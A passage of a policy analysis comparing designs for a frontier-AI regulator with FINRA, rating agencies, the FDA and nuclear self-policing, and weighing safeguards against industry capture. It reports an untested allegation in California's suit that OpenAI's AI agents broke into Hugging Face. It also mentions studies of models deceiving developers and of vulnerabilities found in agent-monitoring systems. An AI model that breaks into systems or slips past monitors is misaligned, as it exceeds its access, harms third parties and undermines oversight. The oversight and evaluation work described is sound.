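Amodei wants a public agency like the one that regulates aviation. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, agrees that the federal government should be able to keep an unsafe model off the market. But he would give the work to a private body that developers fund and the government supervises. He published his plan on July 14, 2026, and wanted the body running before the end of the year.

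### Hassabis's Frontier AI Standards Body

Hassabis would define a frontier model by its scores on benchmarks, or standard tests, which the body would choose and regularly update. Benchmarks could cover a dangerous model trained efficiently enough to fall below the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold. They would apply to models from any country, with open or closed weights. However, the body would then decide which companies it covers, and the companies funding it would have a strong interest in that decision.

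The review before each release would take up to 30 days and cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and attempts to get around safeguards. The body might revise its tests every three months. Developers would help write the tests at first, but later the body would write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

Testing would be voluntary at first and become compulsory once the tests had proved "effective and robust". Hassabis sets no date for the change and does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough. He would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious.

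In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis described a watchdog whose board would have an independent majority that would include winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Industry, government and open-source developers would also have seats. Industry would provide most of the money, because the tests need expensive staff and a lot of computing power.

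### What happened to the federal version

Three days after the essay appeared, Eastland and Cook reported for Bloomberg that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. Under the plan, a new AI regulator would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, but President Trump had not yet seen it. It was unclear who would pay for the regulator or what tests it would run.

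Unlike Hassabis's plan, Bessent's would give Wall Street firms a part in setting standards, since they worry about AI-assisted attacks on their systems. This would be useful because banks are rich, well organised and likely to be victims, so they could be the lasting counterweight to developers that most safety regulators lack. They would probably push hardest on cyberattacks and have less to say about biological weapons.

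By September the federal version had stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, cites a report in The Information that a draft executive order had failed to win enough support inside the administration. It is unclear whether this order contained Bessent's plan. That month Trump instead signed the White House accord with the companies and left the next step to the Super Intelligence Force. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the accord as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

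OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three largest developers, meanwhile planned their own body without government oversight. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to open it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but the reports did not describe any enforcement powers. OpenAI publicly confirmed the collaboration, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, had just accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

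His accusation points to a legal problem. Competitors that agree to delay their products may break antitrust law. In 1975 the Supreme Court let stock exchanges fix brokers' commissions, which would normally have been illegal, because the SEC supervised them. A purely private authority would have no such supervisor, so coordinating the slowdown that Hassabis has in mind would be a serious legal risk.

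### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit corporation that oversees more than 3,000 firms and more than 600,000 brokers. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public has to join. Members pay fees that depend mainly on their revenue, number of brokers and trading volume, and Congress does not vote on its budget. Industry has ten seats on the board, a minority. Member firms elect seven of those ten, with three seats for small firms, one for mid-sized firms and three for large ones.

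When FINRA's investigators find a violation, they can bring a case before a panel that normally consists of a FINRA hearing officer and two people with industry experience. The panel can fine brokers, suspend them or bar them from the business, and it can expel firms. The losing side can appeal to a committee within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The SEC also inspects FINRA, approves most of its rules before they take effect and can rewrite them.

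Courts have recently considered how much of this power a private body may hold. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine Securities, a broker in Utah, until the SEC had reviewed the decision. Immediate expulsion would have put the firm out of business before any public official had approved the decision. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025. The same month it upheld a different scheme, in which a private company helps run a telephone subsidy, because the company only advises a federal agency that makes the decisions.

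A private AI body that blocked a release on its own authority would invite a challenge like Alpine's. Congress could avoid this by having the body test the model and recommend a decision to the government official who would make it, but that official could ignore the recommendation.

### What the industry's money would buy

Better pay is the most obvious advantage, since federal salary limits would not apply. If the body employed 300 people at an average cost of $500,000 each, it would need $150 million a year. That is fifteen times CAISI's budget, but only 0.15% of the revenue of a group of developers that together earn $100 billion. A levy would also protect the body from the annual vote that Fannie Mae exploited to keep its regulator short of money.

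The gain in speed is less certain. The SEC can take up to 240 days to decide on a proposed FINRA rule, but Hassabis wants to revise the tests every three months. To keep that schedule, Congress would have to let an AI body change its tests without prior approval, and the supervisor would then learn about a weaker test only after the body had adopted it.

Supporters also value independence from the White House. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues for independent standard-setting and auditing over a regulator that the White House controls. A private body would make it harder for a president to punish one developer and spare another. But the government would still have to supervise it, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can probably dismiss SEC commissioners at will.

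The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board shows how a private body can come under political control. The board is a non-profit that inspects the auditors of listed companies, and the SEC supervises it. The SEC dismissed the board's chair in 2021, and the next chair left in July 2025 after a new SEC chairman asked her to resign.

### Objections and possible replies

Three authors writing for the Council on Foreign Relations think a body like FINRA could work, but only if its designers solve several problems first. They worry most about funding. They would keep AI companies' money from influencing the standards that define "safe" and "tested", and use industry funds to build testing equipment that every evaluator could share. This addresses the conflict of interest well, but it makes the plan less appealing because someone else would have to pay the people who write the standards.

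The paper also points out that no FINRA inspection has ever produced a national security secret. An AI test might produce instructions for a new cyberattack, and a body with pre-release access to every leading model would attract foreign spies. Hassabis proposes that the body run the most sensitive tests with federal agencies and the national laboratories, which already handle secrets. The Council's paper also warns that this could turn the body into a branch of the intelligence services without the usual protections.

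Foreign governments may not trust an American body that American companies pay for. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) notes that many countries rely on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they approve medicines, so strict American standards for AI could also spread without a treaty. But the FDA is a public agency that earned other countries' trust over decades.

Yoshua Bengio accepts the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wants a "clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory ones, according to Kahn. He also wants independent audits of whether companies meet the standards. Congress could provide the roadmap by writing into the law a date when the tests become compulsory. Without one, developers would have a reason to keep finding faults in the tests, since participation stays voluntary until someone declares them robust.

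Other critics doubt that FINRA is a success worth copying. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find an occasional fine of several million dollars cheaper than obeying the rules. In 2022 FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted". SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA labelled none in the first year, although at least 13 seemed to qualify.

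The consultancy advises law firms in securities disputes, so it has its own interest. FINRA's rule also gives firms one chance to avoid the label by cutting staff, which may explain part of the delay. Even so, a regulator that hesitates to act against 13 small brokers, none of which the economy needs, would find it much harder to confront one of its three largest funders.

Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Framework*, would accept a self-regulatory body only as one part of AI regulation. This condition matters because developers could cite a private body as proof that Congress need not pass a law.

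### Credit ratings

The Council proposal compares industry funding with the funding of credit-rating agencies, which are paid by the companies and banks whose bonds they rate. Until about 1970, investors paid for the ratings. Moody's began charging the issuers of corporate bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher while only Moody's charged issuers, and Standard & Poor's ratings rose to match after it began charging them too.

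This is unusually good evidence that the source of payment affects judgement, because the agencies rated the same bonds. The damage grew much larger when banks began selling complicated mortgage securities. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. Payment was only one cause of the bad ratings. The agencies also had poor data and badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide.

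Banks could also take their business to a more generous rating agency. Developers could not do this under Hassabis's plan, because there would be only one body. The rating agencies' record is therefore a stronger argument against the White House accord, under which each developer chooses and pays its own auditor.

### Drug-review fees

Congress has required drug companies to pay fees to the FDA since 1992, to speed up drug reviews. *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983–2018* (Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim, 2020) found that the fees grew from an average of $66 million a year in the mid-1990s to $820 million a year in 2013–2017. By 2018 the fees covered about 80% of the salaries of staff who review new drugs. Review times fell from more than three years in 1983 to less than one in 2017, though part of that improvement came before the fees.

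The FDA's fee system removes much of the conflict of interest found in credit ratings, because a company pays for its application whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and it cannot choose another reviewer. But the law authorizing the fees expires every five years, and the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry before Congress renews the law. Companies therefore have a regular chance to influence how the agency uses their fees, and they have mainly asked for faster reviews.

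Deadlines may have affected drug safety. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, including withdrawals from the market. FDA economists disputed the data. Even if the finding is right, the benefits of faster access may have outweighed the harm. *Cost–Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that patients gained between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life from faster reviews and lost at most 56,000 to unsafe drugs.

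Hassabis's 30-day deadline would be much tighter. If testers were still investigating a worrying result on the thirtieth day, a rule that let the developer release the model anyway would reward slow answers to the testers' questions. Pausing the 30-day count until the developer answered would mean that slow answers delayed the release.

AI also carries different risks from medicines. People can die when a medicine is delayed, and an unsafe one mostly harms those who take it. An AI model could harm people who never used it, so the favourable balance between speed and safety in the drug industry may not carry over to AI.

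### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

The American nuclear power industry has the best record of policing itself. Operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within months of the accident at Three Mile Island. About every two years, INPO inspectors and engineers on loan from other companies visit each plant and grade it from 1 (best) to 5. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but it shares them with the chief executives, who can see how they compare with their peers. Poor grades can also raise a plant's insurance costs.

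American reactors increased their output from about 56% of the maximum possible in 1980 to 88% in 2000. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's count of significant safety events fell from more than two per reactor in 1985 to about one for every ten reactors in the late 1990s. INPO was not the only cause, because the commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators earned more when their plants ran reliably.

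The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO depended on the public regulator. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the owner's board a damning assessment, and the company's two top executives soon left. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who recounts the case in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), concluded that INPO's peer pressure worked partly because the commission could impose harsher penalties.

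The chemical industry tried policing itself without that threat. After a leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that participating companies reduced their pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside the program. At the time, nobody independently checked whether participants followed the code, and the trade association did not expel those that fell short.

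| What helped INPO | Does it hold for frontier developers? |
|---|---|
| An accident at one plant threatened every operator | Partly: an incident can bring rules for everyone, but rivals may also win the company's customers |
| A public regulator could shut a plant | In the EU, where the Commission can withdraw a model; not in the United States |
| Operators served separate regions and could share what they learned | No: developers compete directly and guard their methods |
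| Every operator belonged | No: three companies planned the Standards Authority, and Chinese developers have little reason to join |
| Insurers charged more for poor performance | Hardly: insurers have little data on AI accidents, and some exclude AI risks altogether |
| Inspectors knew what a well-run plant looked like | Only for some risks, because tests of frontier models are immature |

Congress could create the regulator and make membership compulsory, but competition between the companies is harder to deal with. An engineer whom OpenAI lent to an inspection of Anthropic would see what OpenAI most wants to know, so an AI body would need permanent inspectors, whereas INPO can borrow them from its members. INPO also misses problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's lid, which neither INPO nor the Nuclear Regulatory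 Commission had noticed.

### Private regulators that compete for clients

A government could also license several private regulators and require every developer to hire one of its choice. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum acceptable level of risk, and private regulators would compete to find the cheapest and most effective way to achieve them. Government could withdraw a regulator's licence if its clients failed to achieve those outcomes.

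Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, proposed a system with voluntary membership in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). State senator Jerry McNerney wrote a similar system into California's SB 813.

| | Hadfield and Clark | Ball | SB 813, as introduced in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers join? | Yes | No | No |
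| What a developer gets | Permission to operate | Protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse | A defence in lawsuits over injury or damaged property |
| Who licenses the private body | Government | Government | The state attorney general |

SB 813's original text would have let the attorney general withdraw a private body's licence if it lost its independence from the industry, failed to follow its own plan, or certified a model that later caused significant harm. The last ground would have applied only after the harm had occurred.

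Competition gives verification companies a reason to develop better tests, which a single body might neglect, but it also gives developers a reason to look for the most lenient verifier. Suppose a strict verifier takes four weeks, a lenient one takes one week, and each week of delay costs the developer $100 million. Choosing the lenient verifier would save the developer $300 million. If both charge about $5 million, the strict verifier could not make up the difference even by waiving its fee.

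Credit ratings are a reason for caution here too. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied the growth of Fitch, the third large rating agency. As Fitch gained business, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default.

Hadfield and Clark rely on government to measure regulators' results and punish the lax ones. That could work for common harms such as fraud. For catastrophes, there may be no results to measure for years, so a lax regulator and a strict one would have the same clean record.

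The most promising remedy is to stop companies from choosing their own evaluators. In 2010 Congress told the SEC to consider a system that would assign rating agencies to complicated securities, but the SEC never adopted one. Amodei's plan would also assign evaluators to AI companies, and an experiment in India suggests that assignment can help.

In the state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a random half of 473 factories, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements as a check. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

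The experiment combined all these changes, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Repeating the measurements may have mattered just as much, and that would be much harder in AI. In Gujarat, a second team could visit the same chimney with the same equipment, but a team checking an AI verifier would need the same model with the same safeguards switched off, and enough time to repeat the tests.

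## Which safeguards reduce industry influence, and what do they cost?

The Gujarat experiment changed who chose and paid the auditors. Other regulators have restricted their staff's careers, claimed a legal right to information, stationed people inside companies or let outsiders challenge their decisions. For an AI regulator, the most serious drawback of these safeguards is often losing scarce experts.

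### Jobs and money

A cooling-off period bars officials from joining a company they regulated for some time after they leave office. This makes a favour late in an official's term less valuable to both the official and the company. The danger may be greatest then, since von Knebel cites evidence that commissioners who later joined an industry became more supportive of it in their final year.

Since 2004, senior American bank examiners have had to wait a year before working for a bank they oversaw. Two years before that rule, the examiner in charge of Riggs Bank in Washington had taken a job there, and a Senate inquiry criticised his leniency over the bank's weak controls on money laundering. Von Knebel recommends a wait of at least two years for AI regulators.

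Officials respond to revolving-door rules. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2022) studied a rule that limits federal employees above a certain salary from contacting their old agency for a year after they leave. Unusually many employees earned just under that salary. In agencies with broad powers over well-paying industries, about a third of regulators seemed to give up roughly 5% of their potential pay to stay exempt from the rule.

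Revolving door rules can also reduce a regulator's expertise. *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011) found that commissioners in American states with such laws were less likely to move to the private sector, but also had less expertise and served shorter terms.

The loss could be worse in AI. Suppose a tester could earn $500,000 at a frontier developer and $250,000 at the best employer outside the industry. A two-year ban would cost her $500,000. If she worked at the regulator for four years, that would equal a pay cut of $125,000 a year, more than half of most federal salaries. The regulator could pay her during the ban, but at public expense.

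Recusal, where an official steps aside from cases involving a particular company, loses less expertise than a ban on hiring from developers. Suppose half of a regulator's 40 testers came from four developers, five from each. The ban would leave 20 testers, while recusal would leave 35 for each developer's models. American officials must also step aside from cases involving a company once they start negotiating for a job there. But patent examiners favoured nearby firms that never hired them, and a rule about negotiations would not cover that.

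The Nuclear Regulatory Commission forbids its staff to own shares in many nuclear companies. Divestment is harder for people who leave a private AI company to join a regulator, because they may hold much of their wealth in shares they cannot freely sell. American tax law lets officials who have to sell postpone the tax on their gains, but they still need a buyer. A public listing like the one Anthropic is preparing would make divestment much easier.

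Higher pay makes a job offer from an AI developer less tempting to a regulator's staff. Congress gave the SEC its own pay scale in 2002, after about a third of the staff had left in three years. Departures then fell, although the technology crash had also reduced the number of better-paid jobs. Paying 100 AI testers $150,000 above the usual federal rate would cost $15 million a year, more than CAISI's whole budget.

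A regulator can also train its own experts. In Tennessee, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission teaches inspectors on full-size copies of reactor control rooms, so a recruit doesn't need to have worked for a power company. The training takes years, and in AI some of it would be out of date before the recruit finished.

### A legal right to information

A statutory right of access lets a regulator examine a company without the company's permission, which removes a reason for the regulator to avoid annoying it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, notes that the Federal Trade Commission can already demand non-public information for general studies of an industry, without a specific law-enforcement purpose.

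A vague right of access may not achieve much. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators often get limited time, information and access to models. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, so a developer could dispute what it requires while its model was already on sale. A statute could instead require a minimum testing period, along with access to training records, staff for private interviews, and a version of the model without safeguards.

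Wider access also gives attackers more places to steal secrets from. METR's *Updates* disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key to public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

Testers also need computers. The AI Now Institute warns of a conflict of interest if a regulator rents them from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which sell AI products that it may have to regulate. Buying 1,000 advanced chips instead, at $30,000 each, would cost $30 million, not including the building and electricity. But publicly owned computers only help with models that the regulator can copy onto them. That is easy with open models like DeepSeek's, but developers of closed models would have to hand over their model weights, which are their most valuable files.

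Registration is a less demanding way to stop developers from choosing what officials know. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) describes a national registry that she and two colleagues first proposed in 2023. Before deploying a frontier model, a developer would disclose the model's size, its training data, the tests run on it and any known risks. The developer would not have to pass a test. Only the government would see the information, and it could punish incomplete or fraudulent disclosures.

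Under the proposed registry for frontier models, business customers would also face penalties for using an unregistered model, much as employers do for failing to check that a worker may legally work, so suspending a registration could take a model off the market quickly. If one developer disclosed a dangerous capability that its rivals had not tested for, officials could ask those rivals about it. China has registries for algorithms and chatbots, but the United States has none for frontier models. However, the proposal covers only models that a company wants to deploy, so it might miss a model that a developer used only for its own research.

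### Reports from people who see the problem

Incident reporting works better when people trust whoever receives their reports. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a scheme for pilots to report mistakes, but many feared that the agency would punish them. NASA, which has no power to penalise pilots, took over collecting the reports the next year, and it removes names from them. The FAA normally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days, so it gives up some punishments in return for information it might never have received.

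State AI laws require companies to report their own incidents, so a company's managers decide what counts as one, and officials may disagree. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over safety. He said that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control", including an attack that July in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet tested the allegation.

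Whistleblower laws let employees report misconduct without going through their managers. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that employees exposed 41% of the large fraud cases it studied in health care and 14% of those in other industries. In health care, people who report fraud against the government can collect part of the money recovered. The SEC also pays informants 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases, much like the reward for disclosure in Laffont and Tirole's model.

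California's SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation when they report catastrophic risks, but it does not pay them. Even if it paid them 10 to 30 percent of the penalty, as the SEC does, the law's maximum penalty of $1 million would produce a reward of only $100,000 to $300,000. An engineer with valuable shares in her employer could lose more than that if her report damaged the company.

A dispute at OpenAI shows why employees need a neutral place to complain. In October 2026 the company dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. A tribunal could examine the evidence, and its decision might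 reassure the remaining staff, some of whom Balesni said were afraid to speak to outsiders.

### Inspectors who work inside the company

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s. Each plant must give them free office space and the same access as regular employees, and its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. An inspector can normally stay at one plant for up to seven years. Large banks also have resident examiners, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency replaces the leader of each team about every five years.

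Closer supervision seems to make banks safer. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more attention from supervisors, with banks of similar size in other districts that get less. The banks with more attention held less risky loans and had steadier earnings, without growing more slowly or earning less. The study measured attention in general, so it does not show that examiners need to work inside the bank.

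Resident inspectors may also become too close to the companies they oversee. In 2009 the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. Staff told him that colleagues were too deferential to banks, and one said the problem appeared within weeks of starting the job. These were opinions from inside one institution, but factory inspections provide some quantitative evidence. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions and found that auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before. This supports rotating inspectors, although each new one has to learn how the factory works.

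Inspectors stationed at a company may not examine the part of it where problems arise. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion through a trading operation in London. The New York Times reported that about 110 federal examiners worked at the bank, but none were assigned to the unit responsible.

### The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Evaluators had previously worked under much tighter restrictions. METR (2025) disclosed that when it reviewed OpenAI's safety tests of an open-weight model in 2025, it had to send its summary to the company for approval before publishing it.

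On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The largest team it described comes from Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers.

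| | Nuclear resident inspector | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Federal regulation | Voluntary agreement | Voluntary agreement |
| Who chooses the inspector? | The regulator | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Access | Like a plant employee's | Like the company's own risk staff's, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, data and records |
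| Conversations with staff | Unrestricted | Much as with a colleague, apart from the excluded subjects | Pre-approved staff; others only after telling OpenAI |
| Publication | Regulator publishes reports | No company veto, but narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Penalty for bad findings | Fine or shutdown | None | None |

METR is allowed to say publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions were justified, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of its work. These rights make censorship riskier for a company, because readers at least learn that something is missing.

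The other three arrangements at OpenAI are narrower. METR will examine one large training run and may later assess OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the projects but says they fall short of Altman's pledge, since none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

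Evaluators at OpenAI also lack access to the company's internal messages, according to Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, who spoke in an NPR report carried by Head Topics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. Its evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the evaluators' teams, whereas a nuclear plant cannot approve its inspectors.

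Money can also tie evaluators to the companies they examine. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold shares in those companies or depend on them financially. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to METR's *Featured Research*, and had raised about $71 million in commitments by August. But Anthropic also named the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for that work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties.

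Short visits can still be useful. METR spent three weeks testing the systems that monitor AI agents at Anthropic, and METR and Redwood Research jointly did the same at OpenAI. Both teams found new vulnerabilities. Understanding a whole company takes far more work. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, although they considered the agents' judgement much worse than a person's.

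Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. Stationing 20 public inspectors at each of five developers would take 100 people. At an average of $300,000 each, this would cost an affordable $30 million a year, but there may not be 100 qualified people willing to do the job, let alone enough to replace them when they rotate out.

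### Letting outsiders check the regulator

Publishing records of meetings with lobbyists takes the fewest resources of any outside check. The European Commission has done this for its commissioners' meetings since late 2014. Von Knebel recommends that AI regulators also list the topics discussed, and praises two Peruvian regulators that publish the comments they receive with their reasons for accepting or rejecting each one. A public log makes private lobbying easier to notice, but officials and companies can keep conversations out of it by talking informally.

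Tripartism, Ayres and Braithwaite's plan for including public-interest groups, goes further. The groups would see everything the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with companies, and be able to sue a company that the regulator let off. A company that had won over its regulator would still have to worry about the groups.

American coal mining comes close to this. Miners' representatives can accompany federal inspectors and request inspections. *Coal Mine Safety: Do Unions Make a Difference?* (Morantz, 2013) found that unionised mines had 14% to 32% fewer traumatic injuries than comparable non-union mines between 1993 and 2010. Unions do many other things for safety, so inspection rights may explain only part of the difference. Miners also have an advantage over AI safety groups because they work in the mine and can see the danger themselves.

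A company can defeat tripartism by capturing the third party too. Suppose leniency is worth $100 million to a developer, and winning over the regulator costs $30 million. If one safety group can also sue, and $5 million in grants would keep it quiet, the developer can still get its way for $35 million. Fifteen such groups would raise the total to $105 million, more than the leniency is worth. Ayres and Braithwaite relied on competition between such groups, but few organisations understand frontier models well, and some need developers' cooperation to study them. A captured group can be worse than none, because its silence makes a lenient decision look approved by the public's representatives.

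Even a group that industry has not captured would discourage companies from reporting problems if it sued over every honest mistake. American federal courts also require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury, which would be difficult for a group worried about a catastrophe that has not happened. Public money can at least help groups take part in hearings, as the Canada Energy Regulator's grants do.

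### A second agency, courts and inspectors general

Two agencies with power over the same product protect the public if either can act alone. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after the second crash, European regulators did so a day later, and the FAA the day after that. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that dividing information between regulators can also make each of them less useful to a company that wants to hide something.

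Suppose an AI model needs approval from two agencies, and each would wrongly clear a dangerous model 20% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would clear it only 4% of the time. But if each would also wrongly block a safe model 10% of the time, a safe model would have a 19% chance of being blocked. If both agencies relied on the developer's own tests, they would probably make the same mistakes.

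Having a second regulator doesn't protect against industry influence if a company can choose which one supervises it. In March 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency and was funded by fees from the firms it supervised. Congress later abolished that office. California's suit against OpenAI shows the value of a second authority, because the state's attorney general could act without waiting for the federal government. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this overlap by stopping states from adding their own safety duties.

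Courts can overturn a regulator's decision to favour industry if the regulator fails to justify it. In 1981 the Reagan administration dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in cars. Insurers sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court held that the government had not justified its decision. But courts rarely intervene when an agency fails to punish a company. Rich companies can also use lawsuits to delay rules, and Wei and colleagues found no established remedy for this kind of obstruction. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges have stopped deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. The AI Now Institute therefore advises Congress to give an AI regulator explicit authority to interpret its own statute.

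An inspector general investigates an agency from inside and can read its internal records. In 2002 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general found that the commission had let the damaged Davis-Besse plant keep running into that year, largely to spare its owner the cost of an earlier shutdown. The commission's chairman rejected the finding. Outsiders can rarely get this kind of evidence about an agency's motives. But inspectors general are vulnerable to political interference, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025. Industry can also use them against a regulator, as Fannie Mae's lobbyists did when they sought an investigation of OFHEO.

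None of these safeguards reliably prevents cultural capture, and Wei and colleagues list no remedy for it. Rotation, in-house training and contact with outside critics may help, but a regulator could use all three and still share the industry's outlook if its staff, critics and evaluators all come from the same small research community.

| Safeguard | What it counters | Needs a statute? | Works inside a ministry? | Still helps when firms are few? |
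|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling-off period | Favours to future employers | Usually | Yes | Yes, but makes recruiting harder |
| Recusal and divestment | Ties to particular companies | No | Yes | Partly; each recusal removes a large share of the work |
| Special pay scale | Pull of industry jobs | In the US, usually | Yes | Yes |
| In-house training | Dependence on industry's experts | No | Yes | Yes |
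| Right of access | Withheld information | Yes | Yes | Yes; losing one voluntary source matters more |
| Public computing power | Dependence on companies' equipment | No, but needs public money | Yes | Yes |
| Model registration | Selective disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reporting | Withheld information | Yes, if compulsory | Yes, ideally with a separate recipient | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Hidden evidence | Yes | Yes, if courts or another body hear complaints | Yes, but whistleblowers have few other employers |
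| Resident inspectors with rotation | Withheld information and overfamiliarity | Yes, for compulsory access | Yes | Yes, but rotation is harder |
| Meeting logs | Private lobbying | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tripartism | Private bargains between regulator and company | Yes | Yes | Only if the groups do not depend on the firms |
| Second agency | Capture of one regulator | Yes | Only if the second agency is outside it | Yes, if it does its own tests |
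| Judicial review | Unexplained changes to rules | Yes, if no general law provides it | Yes | Yes, but large firms can also use it to delay rules |
| Inspector general | Hidden favours inside the agency | Yes, for lasting protection | Yes, if ministers cannot block it | Yes |
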